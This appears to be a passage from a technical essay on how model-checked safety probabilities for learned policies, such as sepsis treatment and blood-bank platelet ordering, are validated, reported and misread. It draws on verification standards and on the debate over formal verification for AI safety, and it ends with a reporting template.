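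How much testing the model needs therefore depends on how the model-checked probability is used. A wrong probability does little harm if a blood bank uses the platelet model to choose which ordering policy to try and keeps its usual reserve during the trial. The model needs much more testing if the blood bank uses the 2.9% stockout probability to justify abolishing the reserve, because that decision depends mostly on the model and could leave patients without platelets.

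The US Food and Drug Administration's November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, builds on V&V 40. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, such as machine-learning models. A transition table estimated from patient records, like the one in the sepsis study, does not fit easily into that scope, but the questions about context and consequences apply to it equally.

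NASA's standard for models and simulations (NASA-STD-7009B, revised in 2024) includes a credibility scale that rates several aspects of a simulation separately from 0 to 4, including the origin of its data, its treatment of uncertainty and its validation. The top level for validation requires the simulation to agree with the real system across the system's full range of operation, in its real environment. None of the studies of learned policies described here would reach that level.

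V&V 40 also requires engineers to judge how relevant the validation data are to the context of use. Testing the walking robot on the laboratory floor would provide good evidence for indoor work but much weaker evidence for climbing the ramp outside.

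## Reporting the number, and how it comes to be misread

Researchers who compute a model-checked safety probability usually know the conditions under which it holds. Readers often see the number without those conditions, because papers tend to put the number in the abstract and the conditions near the end.

### How the condition gets lost

Gross states the conditions of the sepsis result clearly, but he warns about applying it to real patients in the limitations section and the conclusion. He presents the analysis as a demonstration of method and leaves medical interpretation to others. Choudhary and colleagues warn in their abstract against using the benchmark to guide medical practice. In his abstract, Gross calls the model a benchmark and a case study and mentions "hard bounds" and a policy that "achieves optimal survival probability", but he doesn't include the warning.

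In the results, statements about the model turn into statements about patients.

| Result in the model | Gross's description | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Under the trained policy, a run that never uses fluids or blood-pressure drugs and ends in survival has probability 0.2159 | About 21.6% of patients survive under observation alone | A fifth of sepsis patients need no treatment |
| Under every policy, the probability of entering a "high SOFA" state is at least 0.4428 | Severe organ dysfunction is largely unavoidable | Better care could not prevent it |
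| The trained policy survives with probability 0.8751, the maximum | The policy matches the theoretical optimum | The network would raise survival from 77% to 87.5% |

The first misreading comes from overlooking that the model's 25 actions cover only fluids and blood-pressure drugs. A patient who received neither could still have had antibiotics and the rest of intensive care, and the transition probabilities already include the effects of that care.

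The 0.4428 depends on which states are labelled "high" on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. The label covers the top quarter of SOFA values in the model, so some states would carry it even if all the patients had been healthier. The figure also includes patients who are already in such a state when they arrive, which no later treatment can prevent. "Every policy" means every way of choosing among the 25 actions, but a hospital has many other treatments.

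The third misreading is to credit the policy with the whole gap between 77% and 87.5%, when some of it may come from using the same estimates to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

The word "exact" makes these misreadings more likely. A reader who sees Gross's exact probability next to an uncertain estimate from patient records will naturally prefer the exact one, even though it describes the table and only the estimate is meant to describe real patients.

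The abstract of the platelet study, *COOL-MC*, gives a 2.9% stockout probability "within a 200-step horizon". It mentions a Markov decision process, but a blood-bank manager may not realise that the demand comes from a formula, or that 200 steps are 100 days. A manager who took each step for a day would underestimate the daily risk by about half.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues studied how often researchers write such conditions down. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on software-controlled machines: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on monitoring and protecting systems while they run. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags. The percentages below are shares of the 637 tags they assigned, not of papers or assumptions.

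| Type of assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other agents, faults and fixed tools | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as motion, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The most common tag, at 35.5%, was for properties of the chosen abstraction, such as a finite number of states. Another 14.3% concerned whether the model fits the real system. Assumptions about starting states made up 6.0%, and assumptions about neural network properties were even rarer. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags, but papers with safety guarantees seldom stated how well the sensors had to work.

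Authors may often make an assumption that they seldom state. A proof that uses the car's exact position assumes an accurate position sensor, even if the paper doesn't mention one. Li and colleagues did find good examples of stated assumptions, such as a safety proof that assumes at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can check that condition against a sensor log.

The survey discusses its limits. Only 10–20% of the material had a second coder, and some assumptions given the broad abstraction tag may have belonged under sensing or neural networks. Page limits may also explain some omissions. The survey therefore shows what researchers publish, and engineers who deploy such systems may keep fuller records.

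Li and colleagues recommend that authors describe the set of starting states, the required sensor quality and the relevant properties of any neural network, and test how the guarantee changes when these change. For random systems they suggest a standard form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω (guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over runs of the system (Ω), and the outer one is over repetitions of the data collection (D). For the toy policy with 100 observations per state, the failure limit α is 0.244 and δ is 0.05. Peper and colleagues use α for the outer level, while Li and colleagues use δ. A report should describe both levels in words, because a reader who knows the other convention could mistake the failure limit for the confidence level.

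### What safety guidance requires

Engineers often present the evidence for a system's safety as a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build one for a machine-learning component. They use "shall" for whatever is mandatory, and several mandatory steps apply to formal verification:

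- Justify in writing that the formal property expresses the safety requirement.
- Demonstrate that the formal model is valid, including its assumptions about the operating environment.
- Monitor the key assumptions while the system operates, and reduce the risk if one fails.

They also recommend reporting evidence in terms that mean something to a safety engineer. Their example of a result that falls short is a proof that an image classifier's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. The proof may be correct, but it gives an engineer little idea of how well the classifier will perform in rain.

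The guidance doesn't explain how to demonstrate that a model is valid. Its template for the safety argument includes the claim that the formal model represents the system well enough, labelled G5.8, but Hawkins and colleagues state that they do not develop it further. A safety case that leaves G5.8 unsupported therefore doesn't meet the guidance, however precise the model checker's result is. The support needed depends on the system. The guidance also focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples.

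In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to learned policies and added that engineers should assess whether the abstraction still captures the system's important elements. In their worked example, a simulated vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. The team estimated a Markov chain from 5,000 simulated runs and checked it with PRISM. They also ran ordinary tests, a third of which started close to the obstacle.

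| | Requirement | Model checking | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.4% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 17.5 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |

The researchers concluded that the vehicle meets the requirements in general but fails two of them near the obstacle, and they recommended returning to an earlier stage of development. Readers of a report with only the model-checked column would have missed this, because the chain averages over random starting positions.

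The other columns also support less than they seem to. With 5,000 runs, the 95% interval around 60.4% is about 59.0% to 61.8%, so the 60% requirement may not hold. With 250 runs, the interval around 57.6% is about 51% to 64%, so the requirement may hold even near the obstacle. An average of 17.5 steps in unsafe zones does not show that every run spends at most 20 steps there. The close agreement between model checking and random tests was also expected, because the chain was estimated from complete runs of the same policy.

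The printed properties also appear to swap two state codes. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas require code 2 with probability at least 0.6 and code 3 with probability at most 0.1. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most runs. This is probably a slip in the text, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but anyone who copied the formulas would check the opposite of the requirement. Writing the property in plain words next to the formula makes such slips easier to catch.

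### The dispute over what proofs can show

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about the gap between model and world long before anyone verified learned policies. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that a proof relates a program to a specification, and that both rest on a model of the world. No proof, he argued, covers the relation between that model and the world. His example was an American warning system that in 1960 mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can cover an algorithm as a mathematical object, but not a program running on a machine, which is a physical process that people can know only through observation. Several verification researchers objected that he had misrepresented their aims.

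Learned components have revived the argument. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components. They propose aiming for provable *statistical* guarantees instead.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. A model-checked safety probability has the same three parts on a much smaller scale.

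In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that such models can be good enough for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs, but the result did not cover the physics of landing or a faulty transistor. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

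His biological example is harder. He argues that a model would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Dickson accepts that models can give rough estimates of failure rates. He objects to the hope for guarantees of zero failures, which he attributes to advocates of these methods. But in the passage he discusses, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the risk from a DNA sequence stay below a conservative bound. One critic of his post adds that other proposals were narrower, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a body, but the synthesizer would give no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

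Dickson also criticizes Steve Omohundro's work with Max Tegmark. Omohundro responded in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that engineers should design systems they can prove safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. He added that engineering fields already have formal models grounded in experiments, and that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce. Another participant replied that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. Stating the second property would require a specification that describes every other system the program might affect. Omohundro then described a narrower goal of building infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break.

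AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs, as Dickson expected. This removes one obstacle, but not the one he emphasizes. A better prover would not reduce the uncertainty in the platelet model's seven demand averages.

Two talks published by the research organisation FAR.AI take opposite sides. *Provably Safe AI* argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison partly supports the sceptics, because the bounds for drugs come from trials on people. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes formally verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

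Both sides can agree that a proof is conditional on its model, but they disagree about how often a model can be good enough. The answer differs between parts of the same system. A blood bank can make its staff issue the oldest platelets first and can refuse any order that would overfill the store. Because it can enforce these parts of the model, a proof about them can hold almost as well in practice as on paper. But it can't make demand follow the Poisson distribution that the model assumes.

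### Comparing policies on one model

An unvalidated safety probability can still be useful. It is often used to rank policies, on the grounds that an error in the model affects them all. But the ranking may be wrong if the policies differ enough in how much they rely on the incorrect model entry.

Suppose the toy model's start state has a third action, a2, which leads to the middle state with probability 0.2, to harm with probability 0.11, and otherwise to safety. The table gives each action's failure probability for different risks of harm after the middle state.

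| Harm after the middle state | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 (the model's value) | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Action a0 beats a1 whatever the risk in the middle state, but it beats a2 only if that risk is below 0.22. An analyst can report this crossover point with the ranking so that readers can judge whether the true risk might exceed it.

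When many entries are uncertain, the coupling argument bounds how far errors can move each policy's failure probability. If that bound is B, a gap larger than 2B between two policies guarantees that their order is correct. This condition is often too strict to help. The trained platelet policy runs out of stock with probability 0.029 and the best policy almost never does, but the bound would guarantee that order only if every day's demand distribution were within about 0.00015 of the truth. Rerunning both policies with several plausible demand patterns is more informative.

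The sepsis benchmark shows how a ranking can depend on a modelling choice. With a threshold of 20 cases per action, the doctors' estimated policy ties with random treatment, but with a threshold of five it beats it. A ranking is also biased if one policy was trained on the table and the others were not, as when the trained network is compared with the doctors' policy.

Readers should also check that the optimal figures in a comparison all come from one policy. Gross gives the optimal platelet policy a stockout probability of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ and no chance of filling the store. But a bank that never orders will also never fill its store, so the two figures could come from different policies, each optimal on one measure. If so, they don't show that any single policy can beat the trained one on both.

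### Finding design faults

Model checking can also find states in which the network makes a poor choice. The network's action in a given state does not depend on the model's transition probabilities, so errors in them affect only how often the fault matters. An engineer can confirm the action by feeding the same inputs to the deployed network. Fault-finding is therefore the safest use of an unvalidated model, provided that the state can occur in reality.

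In the platelet study, Gross disconnected the network's inputs one at a time. Removing the day of the week or the amount of the oldest stock lowered the stockout probability, by up to 30%. This suggests the network had not learned to use either input well to avoid stockouts, although both may help it avoid waste.

Disconnecting the input for the number of units on order changed nothing. Gross suggests that the policy infers what it needs from the stock. In the model, every order arrives before the policy places the next one, so nothing is outstanding when it decides. In a bank with late deliveries, a network that ignores outstanding orders could order the same units twice. This fault cannot occur in the model, but the test suggests where to look for it.

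Finding no faults is weak evidence, since the search covers only the states and properties that someone put in.

Imrie and colleagues point out that building a formal model is useful in itself because it makes engineers explore the problem. In the platelet model, for example, someone had to decide whether "empty" means no stock or unmet demand, and a blood bank should settle that question before it deploys any ordering policy.

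### Rejecting a policy on favourable assumptions

An unvalidated model can sometimes show that a policy is unacceptable. If the model is at least as favourable as reality, the true failure probability is at least as high as the computed one. In the toy model, even if the middle state is completely harmless, a policy that starts with a1 fails with probability 0.6, four times the limit of 0.15. This conclusion depends on a single entry, which an engineer can test directly.

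With an interval MDP, the analyst computes the best case within the ranges instead of the worst. If even the best case exceeds the limit, no table within the ranges makes the policy acceptable.

The argument fails if some of the assumptions make the model harder than reality. Suppose a blood bank tolerates a stockout probability of 1% over 100 days and wants to reject the platelet policy because its checked probability is 2.9%. The model leaves out failed deliveries and separate blood types, which makes it easier than reality. But it may exaggerate how much demand varies, and it doesn't allow emergency deliveries from another bank. The true probability could therefore be below 1%. To reject the policy based on the check, the bank would have to rerun it with less variable demand and emergency deliveries, and still find a probability above 1%.

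### A reporting template

The template below has nine entries. The right-hand column fills them in for the platelet claim and marks in bold what the paper does not report. An author who has no information for an entry should write "not reported" or "none", because readers rarely notice a missing line.

| Entry | What to state | The platelet claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Weights file, how the policy picks actions, any fallback or filter | Network with three layers of 256 neurons, one fixed action per state. **Weights version and use of the fallback rule not reported** |
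| Property | The unsafe event in words and as a formula | Total stock reaches zero. Unmet demand does not count if a delivery then refills the store |
| Horizon | Steps and real time | 200 steps, or 100 days |
| Start | One state, an average or the worst of a region | **Initial stock and weekday not reported** |
| Source of the model | Data, assumptions and uncertainty | Built by hand, with seven average demands from a study of a Dutch regional blood bank and an assumed Poisson distribution. **No range for errors in demand reported** |
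| Abstraction | What was grouped or cut off, and the effect | Four pools per unit, daily demand of at most 20 units, stock of at most 30. **Effect on the result not reported** |
| Solver error | Tool, version, method and precision | Storm 1.7.0. **Method and precision not reported**, but with a step limit only rounding matters |
| Validation | Comparison with new data from the real system | **None reported** |
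| Scope | Where the claim applies and what the model omits | One bank in ordinary weeks, without holidays, failed deliveries or separate blood types |

The paper gives results for several time limits but none for different levels of demand, although Gross mentions such tests as a possible use of the tool.

With these entries, the claim becomes:

In a hand-built model of one Dutch regional blood bank, total stock reaches zero within 100 days with probability 0.029 under the trained ordering policy. Demand in the model is Poisson, averaging 144 pools a week, and deliveries never fail. The probability applies to one starting stock and weekday, which the paper does not report, and it does not account for errors in the demand figures. The paper reports no comparison with stockouts at a real blood bank.

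An abstract has less room, but one sentence can keep the main condition: "In a model that assumes Poisson demand, the trained policy runs out of stock within 100 days with probability 2.9%."
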